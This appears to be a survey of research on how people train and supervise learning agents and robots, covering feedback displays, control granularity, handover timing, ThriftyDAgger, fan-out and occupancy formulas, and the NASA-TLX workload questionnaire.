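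*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, looks for more direct evidence of distraction, partly in which boards people rated. After about the first 300 moves, people who saw the uncertainty chart rated a wider range of boards, and later they gave many ratings on boards with a hump in the middle. Within that group, the more selective trainers had better agents.

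Li and colleagues also ran a simulation. They took the ratings from the people who had no chart, added a random rating with probability ε wherever someone had stayed silent, and trained new agents on the altered data. With ε at 0.25, the agents came very close to the uncertainty group in both final performance and average uncertainty. A moderate number of careless ratings could therefore do this much damage, but the simulation doesn't show that the chart caused the carelessness, since bored or curious trainers would produce the same data.

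They also found that trainers with higher empathy scores tended to have worse agents in the uncertainty group (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps these trainers wanted to relieve the agent's apparent confusion. But the paper tests 24 correlations between personality and training, and if those tests were independent, there would be roughly a 9% chance of at least one result that strong by luck.

If people do work towards whatever is on display, a more prominent score should lead to better agents. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), 85 people trained Tetris agents on Facebook, some with a leaderboard that compared their agent with other people's. The leaderboard led to more training and better agents. Some people also received notifications about their ranking, which increased the average training time but, that paper reported, didn't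 improve the agents any further. The abstract of *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), an article on an 85-person study of the same design, reports that the notifications did improve learning, so it is unclear whether they help.

The larger test took place in a science museum, where 561 visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Everyone could see their own agent's performance, and some could also see how the agents of their family or friends ranked. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) report in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* that visitors who saw the ranking gave slightly more ratings (p = 0.05, a small effect size of 0.10). The improvement in their agents was not significant (p = 0.30). Together, these studies provide good evidence that a display changes how much people do, but much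 weaker evidence that it changes how well the agent learns.

Agents can learn less well even when they receive more feedback. In an experiment by Knox, Stone and colleagues, the agent deliberately chose worse actions whenever the trainer's feedback became sparse. According to Li's group, trainers responded by giving feedback more often, but the agents still performed worse than ordinary ones.

Showing the robot's uncertainty can also help people teach it. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, wrapped an inflatable sleeve around a robot arm that people taught by pushing it through a task. The sleeve inflated wherever the robot's uncertainty was high. People taught faster and gave more informative demonstrations with the sleeve than with a screen, and they preferred it. In a version with three separate signals,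 people did better with all three at the spot they were already holding than with the signals spread along the arm.

This is good evidence about where to put a signal, but weaker evidence for showing uncertainty at all, because the measure of improvement was the drop in the robot's uncertainty, which people were watching. Still, a demonstration in an uncertain region gives the robot something to copy, whereas a random keypress in Tetris only shrank the bar. The safest number to display is one that can't improve unless the agent does. The system could still use uncertainty to choose which episodes to show, without displaying it to the operator.

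With a badly chosen display, people may give plenty of feedback while the agent's test results stay flat. If the display shows no sign of progress, they may stop giving feedback. In the Tetris experiment, everyone without a chart had stopped by move 2,800. Some decline is normal, since people give copious feedback early in training and little after that, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*. It is a warning sign if the operator stops while the agent is still making mistakes the operator could fix.

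### How fine the controls should be

Steering a robot directly gives the operator the most control but the least time to rest. The operator can instead set waypoints for the robot to drive to, or give a command such as "go round to the left" and let the robot work out the route.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (November 2026) compared steering a helper robot with giving it commands as ways to control a group. In a virtual-reality game, 24 people used a robot sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. With one interface, they steered the dog by joystick. With the other, they pressed buttons for four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. In a two-by-two within-subject design, each person used both interfaces with a flock that kept close together and with a looser one. After some practice, they played scored rounds of 90 seconds each.

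The commands contain a good deal of skill. For "drive", the program finds the centre of the flock, C, and its radius, R, and sends the dog to the point

C − (R + d) × û

where û is the direction from the flock to the pen and d is a safety margin. If the pen is due north, the flock's radius is 10 metres and the margin is 3, the dog goes to a point 13 metres south of the centre. The program keeps updating this point as the flock moves. With the joystick, the person has to do all of this by eye.

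People penned 20 animals on average with the commands and 10 with the joystick. Mean workload was lower with the commands, at 9.66 against 11.87 (p < 0.001). The looser flock was much harder to pen but did not significantly change workload, so workload seems to have depended more on how people controlled the dog than on how well the round went. The paper also argues that joystick control suffers more when the flock is unstable, but it found no significant interaction between interface and flock (p = 0.133).

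The paper's suggestion that the fixed clock kept temporal demand from falling makes sense, because a person giving commands still had to watch the flock and switch commands at the right moment. But the paper reports only the average of the six workload ratings, so the suggestion is untested. A designer who wants to reduce time pressure should probably change the pace of the task as well as the controls.

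Despite the better scores, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick. One wanted control of the dog at all times. Another liked the commands but said the dog sometimes circled too tightly, and asked for a button to adjust the arc. Fourteen participants proposed a hybrid, and the paper recommends commands that the operator can override by steering.

The choice of controls also affects a learning agent's training data. If someone presses "drive" and a program moves the dog, a record of the dog's movements mostly reflects the program's skill. That may be an advantage, but the record can't teach the agent a manoeuvre that none of the buttons allows.

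When controls are too fine, the operator makes constant small adjustments and can't look away. Controls that are too coarse lead the operator to repeat commands, or to switch rapidly between two commands when the right action lies between them.

A missing control can also cause problems. Thomaz and Breazeal watched people train an agent in a video game with rewards and punishments. People also tried to use the reward signal to guide what the agent did next, which disrupted its learning. Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate channel for guidance. A builder can look for this misuse of the reward signal by checking the logs for rewards given before the agent has done anything to earn them.

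### How control passes back and forth

Agents often act faster than people can react. The TAMER algorithm deals with this by estimating which action a late keypress refers to. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let’s Do the Time Warp Again*, let the person point to the moment instead. Their system, Time Warp, works like this:

1. The person watches the agent play the arcade game Frogger and presses a key on seeing a mistake. The game pauses.
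2. The person steps back through recent moments of the game, up to 50 states, and picks the place to intervene.
3. A second signal hands over control. The game returns to that moment, and so do the agent's learned weights, which erases anything it has learned since.
4. The person plays until they signal that they are giving control back, or until the frog dies or gets home. The agent learns from the person's actions as if they were its own.

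Forty-nine college students each had up to ten minutes and 5,000 actions to help the agents. The agents then continued training alone and eventually earned an average reward of 40.96 per episode, compared with 26.38 for agents that had no help. Agents taught by automated teachers earned about the same or slightly more, at 41.78 to 44.80, but each automated teacher relied on an agent that had already learned the game. Burn and colleagues did not test a version without the rewind, so it's unclear how much the rewind contributed. They also did not measure workload, though pausing presumably reduces temporal demand because the game doesn't keep running while the person chooses a moment.

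But the pause ended when the person took control. If they then pressed nothing, the system recorded "do nothing" as their action and counted it against their budget. In a game that runs at 30 steps per second, someone who hesitated for two seconds would use up 60 of their 5,000 actions. Most of the students used their budget quickly. A better version would stay paused until the first real keypress, or leave idle steps out of the count.

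Slowing down is a gentler option when the operator wants to keep watching. Trainers in Li's Tetris experiment could change the speed of the falling pieces with two keys, and could also pause. A physical robot can often pause or slow down, but it can't undo a spilled drink. The operator could still rewind a recording to mark where things went wrong.

A designer also has to decide whether an instruction interrupts the agent or waits. In AgentGUI, a message from the user interrupts the agent, while a change to the written task description takes effect only after the current turn. Having both is useful because an urgent correction can't wait and a minor one may not be worth an interruption.

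Bad handovers leave traces in the logs. Long idle stretches after a takeover suggest that the person didn't yet understand the situation. If the same person takes control again seconds after giving it back, the agent may have resumed in a position that it couldn't handle. (When the system should call for help, and how it should alert someone who isn't watching, are separate questions.)

### How the person learns what their help did

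After pressing a key, an operator may want to know whether the system received the input, whether the agent followed it, and whether the agent improved as a result. Answering these questions requires different displays.

The easiest thing to show people is that the system has received their rating. In Li's Tetris interface, the screen flashed blue for a positive rating and red for a negative one. Without this kind of signal, people may press again to be sure, and Li's interface counted a second press as a stronger rating.

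Whether the agent follows advice has a large effect on how people feel about teaching it. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, had people guide an agent through a Minecraft maze with the arrow keys. They could see only part of the maze at a time. Twenty-four people took part in a version without hazards, and 30 in a version where stepping into water ended the attempt. Each person trained four agents:

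- one followed each piece of advice for a single step,
- one kept going in the advised direction for five steps unless the person interrupted,
- one followed advice only 60% of the time, and
- one stood still for two seconds before following it for a single step.

People found the 60% agent by far the most frustrating, and they also rated it worst on the other measures, including perceived intelligence. When participants in the first experiment explained what had frustrated them, the most common topic was whether the agents did as they were told, which 67% mentioned. In the second experiment, 50% mentioned this and 7% complained about having to repeat themselves.

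In the first experiment, people gave less advice to the agents they trained later in the session, which Srivastava and colleagues put down to fatigue or disengagement. The exception was the 60% agent, which went on receiving as much advice as before. A steady stream of input can therefore mean that people are trying to get through to an agent that doesn't respond, and not that they are enjoying the work. (The paper prints an F statistic of 0.25 for this effect of order, which doesn't fit its p-value of 0.003. The other figures in the same table imply an F of about 9.2, which does.)

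The two-second delay had mixed effects. In an earlier experiment where people could see the whole maze, they rated the delayed agent worst. In the maze with hidden parts and water, the delayed agent caused the least frustration, perhaps because people had time to think, but it took much longer to train and did somewhat worse than the agent that responded at once. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay when the teacher can't see everything. That seems reasonable if the agent visibly acknowledges the advice during the delay, since otherwise the teacher may think the agent has ignored it.

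The five-step agent was the easiest to understand, but in the maze without hazards it received more advice than the single-step agent. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that people kept interrupting it to change its direction. It also used a different learning algorithm from the others, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

An agent can also show what it is about to do. Thomaz and Breazeal gave their agent a gaze that showed its uncertainty and likely next actions. According to Li's group, this reduced unnecessary guidance from the teacher but did not improve learning any further. The gaze was still useful because the person did less work for the same learning.

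It is hard to show operators whether their help has improved the agent, because early scores can mislead. Burn and colleagues tested each Frogger agent as soon as its human teacher had finished. The agents that scored above average in that test later levelled off at 39.27, while the rest reached 42.22 (p = 0.006). The teachers who seemed worse may have led their agents through more of the game, giving the agents more to build on. A chart of the agent's current score, as in the Tetris experiment, could have encouraged the teachers to use the less effective approach.

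## Deciding when the person steps in and how many agents one person can help

Either the operator watches the agent and decides when to step in, or the system decides and calls the operator. The choice affects how much else the operator can do, including helping other agents.

### Constant watching or repeated interruption

With operator-triggered help, a person watches the agent and takes over whenever that seems necessary. Saunders and colleagues protected their Atari agents this way for 4.5 hours. This approach needs no extra software, and people can recognise dangers that the agent can't detect. But the person has to watch constantly, and attention fades over time.

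With agent-triggered help, the system estimates when the agent needs help and alerts the operator, who can do other work until then. Each alert interrupts that work, and the operator has to find out what has gone wrong with the agent and afterwards remember where they left off. The system can also miss problems, because it sends no alert when an agent is confident but heading for disaster.

People also differ in how well they time their help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience of robotics or AI, and five had a lot. Everyone saw the same recording and could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map. The session then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much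 ground the robot covered.

Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to an obstacle. Waiting longer gave the robot time to free itself. Help from more experienced people increased the area the robot explored, whereas novices' help made no significant difference (p = 0.13) and sometimes made things worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Confidence was a poor predictor of whose help was useful. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, the most experienced group 6.8, and the middle group only 4.2.

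The statistical test on timing treats all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Most participants said they preferred the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues recommend more prompting for novices and fewer interruptions for experts. This recommendation fits the timing results, but expertise had no significant effect on whether participants wanted the robot to ask.

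### ThriftyDAgger: asking for help on a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot decides when to call for human help based on how unfamiliar the situation is and how likely it is to fail. The robot learns from corrections by copying the operator's actions, rather than from a reward as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder, starting from 30 human demonstrations.

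To estimate novelty, the system trains five neural networks on different random samples of the operator's actions. The networks output similar movements in familiar situations and more varied ones in unfamiliar situations. The novelty score is the variance of these outputs, averaged over the components of the movement. For example, if the networks output movements of the gripper to the right of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 cm, the variance is 0.004. If they output 2, −1, 0, 3 and 1 cm, the variance is 2.

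Novelty alone isn't enough, because a robot can fail in a situation that it has seen many times. The ring has to be in almost exactly the right position above the cylinder, however often the robot has been there before. The system therefore also learns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the probability that the robot will eventually succeed if it takes action a in state s. The risk is

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

To train Q, the system moves the estimate towards 1 when the robot has reached the goal, and otherwise towards γ times the estimate for the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.9999, so discounting has little effect, and a robot with about a 70% chance of success has a risk of about 0.3.

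The operator chooses a budget, α, which is the share of steps on which the system should ask for help. The system uses α to set the thresholds for novelty and risk. If α is 0.01, it sets each threshold at the level that 1% of the robot's past states exceed. It updates the thresholds after each episode.

Either score can trigger a call, so the total number of calls can reach almost twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered a call on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe each figure as roughly within the 1% budget, but the operator has to answer both kinds of call. An operator who can answer calls on only 1% of steps should probably set α to 0.5%.

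Once the operator has control, the system hands it back only if two conditions hold:

- The robot's proposed action is close to what the operator is doing. The squared difference has to be below its average over the states that the operator has visited.
- The risk is below its median over the robot's past states.

The condition for returning control to the robot is much stricter than the one for calling the operator. If both used the same threshold, a robot near it could call for help, improve slightly, take control back and call again a moment later. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

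The result is fewer but longer takeovers. Whether that makes the operator's job easier depends on how much each switch costs, which the paper expresses as a formula:

burden = C × (L + I)

The burden on the operator can be measured as C × (L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the number of steps lost in switching to the operator and back, and I is the number of actions per takeover. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, while SafeDAgger, an earlier method, averaged 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less only if a switch takes more than about eight steps.

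SafeDAgger calls the operator when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the operator's, and hands control back as soon as the predicted difference is small again. LazyDAgger uses the same classifier with a stricter condition for handing control back. In HG-DAgger, the operator watches the robot and decides when to take control and when to give it back.

After training, the robot placed the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Without either the novelty score or the risk score, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in only 49. Part of its lead over HG-DAgger may come from extra data, since it collected about 4,150 human actions during training and HG-DAgger about 1,700. In a second task, stacking blocks, HG-DAgger did slightly better than ThriftyDAgger (56 against 52).

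### What ten operators made of it

To find out how the methods affect people, Hoque and colleagues had ten participants each supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Each participant used all four methods, in random order. With the three agent-triggered methods, they played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and had no game to play.

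| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Rings placed by the three robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent controlling a robot | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on both the robots' task and the memory card game. Participants also found it less mentally demanding and frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger, and about as demanding and frustrating as LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots. With SafeDAgger, they complained that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations, which kept them from getting on with the game. The HG-DAgger result is more striking, because people rated watching three robots as harder than helping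 them and playing the game at the same time.

However, participants rated only mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. They gave their ratings after finishing all four conditions, so they had to remember how the first had felt. Nobody asked them whether the chimes made them feel rushed. During a takeover, the simulation also paused until the operator's next keypress. Real robots wouldn't do this, so time pressure was probably lower than in a warehouse.

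### A robot that learns when to ask

ThriftyDAgger estimates whether the robot is likely to fail, but not whether a person could help, so it may interrupt a novice with a problem the novice can't solve. In the later *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that considers both the robot's likelihood of failing and the person's ability to help. The task was again exploration, and at each step the policy chose whether to carry on or ask for help from an operator, who could place waypoints.

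The policy learned from 134 recorded episodes in a simulator, with no further trial and error. The researchers used the earlier study of 27 people to build simulated novices and experts, whose waypoints added variety to the training data. The reward had three parts:

- At every step, the robot earned 1 if it had explored new ground since the previous step and lost 1 if it hadn't.
- If it asked for help and the operator responded, it earned 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the area gained after the help. If it gained nothing, it lost 1.
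- If it asked and the operator didn't respond, it lost 1 if it made progress anyway and earned 1 if it stayed stuck.

The reward is about 6 for a tiny gain in area after help, 9.8 for a gain of 2 square metres, and 10.9 for a gain of 5. It cannot exceed 11 however large the gain, so it hardly distinguishes useful help from extremely useful help.

This reward also barely accounts for the operator's time. The robot loses a point for an unnecessary request only if the operator ignores it. If the operator answers and the robot then makes any progress, it earns at least 6 points, even if it would have made the same progress alone. Someone building a system for a busy operator could subtract a fixed number of points for every request. To check whether help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with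 help on average.

The network that determines when to request help also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful a person's help would be. It mostly requested help when it predicted little progress alone, and in those cases it did so more often when it predicted that help would be useful.

In the real-world test, 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute missions in random order. One mission had no alerts. In another, the system sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the learned policy decided when to send alerts. In every mission, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

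| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the fixed thresholds (p = 0.042). People explored more with it than with fixed thresholds or no alerts, and they reported significantly less workload (p = 0.017 compared with fixed thresholds, p = 0.001 compared with no alerts). Trust (p = 0.33) and people's ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly. Trust may have been slightly higher with fixed thresholds because those alerts came when the robot had visibly stopped, which is when people expected them.

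Most of the drop in workload came from having alerts at all. The fixed thresholds lowered the workload score by 7.8 points, and the learned policy lowered it by another 4.3. Participants said the alerts saved them from having to keep checking on the robot, especially while they were busy with the photographs. Most of the gain in exploration came from the learned policy, which added 82 square metres to the 27 gained with fixed thresholds. Better timing therefore seems to matter more for the robot's progress than for the person's workload.

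The learned policy interrupted people about every 56 seconds, compared with every 35 seconds for the fixed thresholds. Even the lower rate, though it may be tolerable for ten minutes of checking photographs, would be disruptive for someone writing a report.

The robot learned when to ask for help, but it didn't learn to explore better from the help it received. The policy also stayed fixed during the missions, so it couldn't adapt to an operator who was especially good or bad at helping. Jiang and colleagues write that the policy helps novices "without compromising expert performance", but the evidence about experts comes from simulation because the participants in the real-world test were mostly novices. The simulated operators also answered every alert immediately. Real people sometimes delay or ignore an alert, and they would presumably do so more often if several robots were asking.

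### Fan-out: how many agents one person can help

If an agent can work alone for long enough, the operator can help other agents in the meantime. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this with two quantities. Neglect time is the average time an agent can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

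Suppose the operator has just finished helping one agent. Until its neglect time runs out, the operator can help others one after another, and each takes one interaction time. The number that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first agent gives the fan-out, the largest number of similar agents that one operator can keep working:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

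With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator spends 15 seconds on each agent in every 75-second cycle, so each takes up 20% of the operator's time. This share is the occupancy:

occupancy = number of agents × interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If each agent needs 20% of the operator's time, three agents occupy the operator for 60% of the time, four for 80%, and five for 100%. Fan-out is the number of agents at which occupancy reaches 100%, so an operator with that many agents has no time to rest, think ahead or deal with anything unexpected.

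When the agents differ, each one's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to help all the others. An agent that can work alone for only 20 seconds can't share an operator with two agents that need 15 seconds of help each, because it would sometimes have to wait 30 seconds. This is true even if the other two can then work alone for an hour.

Neglect time and fan-out both depend on what counts as acceptable performance. If the builder accepts slower or less accurate work, neglect time gets longer and fan-out rises. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A high fan-out is therefore useful only if the agents also get more done.

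Neglect time is hard to measure without an operator. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long they worked before getting stuck. These times were much longer than those in real use, because people redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end ahead and gave the robots short, easy goals when they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got better results by timing each robot from one command until it stopped making progress or received another.

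They then measured fan-out by giving people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were working at a time. Eight people raced each other through a series of mazes for prize money, because earlier volunteers without prizes hadn't tried very hard. On average, they kept 1.5 robots going if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 if they could plan a route around nearby ones. For the planning robots, the average rose from 5.1 to 9.1 with fewer obstacles, and fell from 5.1 to 4.0 with a smaller display that people had to scroll. Fan-out therefore depends on the agent, the task and the interface, and a builder can't apply a figure measured for one combination to another.

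Crandall and colleagues tested whether such measurements can predict how well a team will perform. They used data from one group of people to predict how quickly another 24 would collect nine targets with three simulated robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, people with the less capable robots finished sooner than predicted, because they stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any that had no target nearby. The formula assumes that every agent always needs help, but people can sometimes do better by leaving one idle.

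### Why the usable number is lower

The formula for fan-out also assumes that agents need help one at a time, at regular intervals. Real agents sometimes need help together. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary at random (following exponential distributions) around the averages of 60 and 15 seconds, and the operator answers requests in the order they arrive. A standard queueing calculation then gives these waits:

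| Agents | Occupancy with perfect timing | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 55% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 100% | 69% | 19 seconds |

With five agents, the average wait is longer than the time spent helping. Yet the operator is free for about a fifth of the time, because requests come in clusters with gaps between them. Agents that are already waiting can't make new requests, so the operator is busy a little less than with perfect timing. Waiting only delays a robot that stops safely, but a drone that is drifting off course could crash.

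The operator also needs time to switch between agents. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. When the researchers slowed the bouncing robots down, people controlled more of them, but an indirect measure of the effort per interaction also rose, by about 40% from the fastest robots to the slowest. Interaction time measured with one agent is therefore likely to underestimate the time each interaction takes with five. If switching adds 5 seconds in the example, fan-out falls from 5 to 4, and three agents occupy the operator for 75% of the time instead of 60%.

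Fan-out also does not show how often the operator has to switch, because it depends only on the ratio of the two times. In the study with three robots and a card game, each SafeDAgger robot worked for about 32 steps between takeovers and then needed about 11 steps of help. For LazyDAgger, the figures were about 72 and 22. The two methods have almost the same fan-out, 4.0 and 4.3, but SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often, and they found it more demanding and frustrating.

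A further delay arises when the operator doesn't notice that an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the running example, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces the fan-out from 5 to 3. The wait includes the time in the queue and the time before the operator notices the problem.

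Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones in an easier session with few changes of plan and a harder one with many. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that carried out the main actions itself unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) in the harder session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

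One of the displays was designed to reduce future workload by warning people about busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. In the harder session, people using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

The size of these drops is uncertain. Only three people used each display, and the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing, although some operators may have been thinking. The waits also came from a test with four drones and would presumably have been shorter with two, so the revised formula doesn't give an exact number of drones a person could manage. But it does suggest that alerts can help most where operators fail to notice problems. If problems mostly wait because the operator is busy, more alerts will make the queue more obvious but won't shorten it.

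### How busy an operator should be

A builder who wants to leave the operator some slack needs to cap occupancy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example with 60 and 15 seconds, that cap would allow three agents (60%) but not four (80%). If switching takes another 5 seconds, the limit falls to two. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in a study of several operators supervising robots together, also suggest that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

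The 70% figure comes from people supervising vehicles, not teaching learning agents, so it is a starting point for a pilot test, not a safe limit. It also leaves out other work. People controlled the robots for 58% of the session with ThriftyDAgger and 73% with SafeDAgger, but with both methods they spent the rest of the time on the card game. Occupancy also measures time rather than difficulty. Crandall and colleagues use it to estimate workload only "insofar as time commitment predicts workload". An operator who spends 60% of the day freeing robots from tight corners may well be more tired than one who spends 80% of it confirming routine deliveries.

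None of these fan-out experiments used learning agents. As an agent improves, its neglect time should get longer. If neglect time rises from 15 to 60 seconds while interaction time stays at 15, fan-out rises from 2 to 5, and the number of agents one operator can help under the 70% ceiling rises from one to three. An operator could therefore start with one agent and add more during training, as long as someone keeps measuring both times. Interaction time may also rise if the agent learns to handle the easy problems and needs help only with the hard ones.

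A fixed budget can cancel out this gain. ThriftyDAgger keeps updating its thresholds so that a given share of the robot's past states exceeds them. A robot that has become very reliable will still ask for help in roughly its worst 1% of situations, even if it could handle most of them alone. The operator gets no extra free time unless someone lowers the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest setting it higher during training than in later use, and lower at night, when fewer operators are available.

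## Rating mental and temporal demand with NASA-TLX

Researchers usually measure how demanding an operator's work feels by asking the operator, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Its six scales include separate ones for mental and temporal demand. People fill it in just after a task, and doing so takes about a minute.

### Where the six questions came from

Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed the questionnaire in the 1980s, originally for aviation. They had noticed that people mean different things by "workload". One pilot may be thinking of time pressure and another of effort, so equal ratings can describe different experiences.

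In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) describe how they looked for the components of workload. They first asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors amounted to workload. This hardly narrowed the list, because more than 60% of respondents accepted at least 14 of them. They then had people fill in ten scales after laboratory tasks and simulated flights, one for overall workload and nine for task difficulty, time pressure, own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity. They chose the final six questions using 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 participants in 16 experiments.

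How much temporal demand, or time pressure, adds to workload depends heavily on the task. Participants said in advance that time pressure mattered most to workload, but their ratings of task difficulty correlated much more closely with overall workload (0.83) than their ratings of time pressure did (0.60). Hart and Staveland suspected that this was because few of the experiments varied time pressure on purpose, and their breakdown by task supports this explanation. Time pressure accounted for 55% of the variation in overall workload in a simulation of supervisory control, where they did vary the pace, and 13% in the flight simulator.

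For the final version, Hart and Staveland dropped stress, fatigue and type of activity, merged the two kinds of effort, and split task difficulty into mental demand and physical demand. They couldn't test this split with the old data, so they ran another study in which six men did 13 tasks. The correlation with overall workload was 0.84 for mental demand and 0.67 for temporal demand. In a separate study, people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83.

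Leaving the fatigue scale out of NASA-TLX matters for long sessions. Fatigue ratings were only weakly related to overall workload in the original data, but most of the experiments varied the order of the tasks so that fatigue would cancel out. Researchers who want to know whether an operator is worn out after four hours have to ask separately.

### The questions and the two scores

Each scale is a line with 21 marks, and the researcher converts the chosen mark to a number from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The table paraphrases the questions and gives invented answers from an operator who has just spent half an hour correcting a robot arm.

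| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling and other bodily activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Performance | How successful and satisfied the person feels, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
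| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How irritated, discouraged or stressed the person felt | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Sum | | 270 | 15 | 855 |

The raw score, often called raw TLX, is the plain average of the ratings:

270 / 6 = 45

The weighted score needs a further step. The operator sees the names of the scales in pairs, such as effort and frustration, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. Six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. The weighted score is then

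855 / 15 = 57

The raw score counts all six aspects equally, while the weighted score gives more weight to the aspects this operator considers important. More than half of the 12-point gap between the scores comes from physical demand, which has a weight of zero. Without that scale, the unweighted average would be 52.

The performance scale is easy to misread because it runs from good to poor, so a low mark means success, while a high mark on the other five scales means a high load. Hart and Staveland chose this direction because better performance usually goes with lower workload, and they warned that people might expect the opposite. If the operator in the example means to report a good session but marks 70 instead of 30, the raw score rises from 45 to 52 and the weighted score from 57 to 62. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the layout of the questionnaire,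 found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers. An experimenter can catch some of these errors by comparing the ratings with the results. For example, a person who rates their performance at 95 after their robot succeeded every time has probably misread the scale.

### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

Hart and Staveland meant the weights to describe a particular kind of task. They had first tried weights based on each person's general idea of workload, but these hardly made scores more sensitive to changes in the task, though they did make them vary less between people. Hart's later survey of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), instead describes participants choosing the weights at the start of a study according to their personal definition of workload, which is close to the method she and Staveland had set aside.

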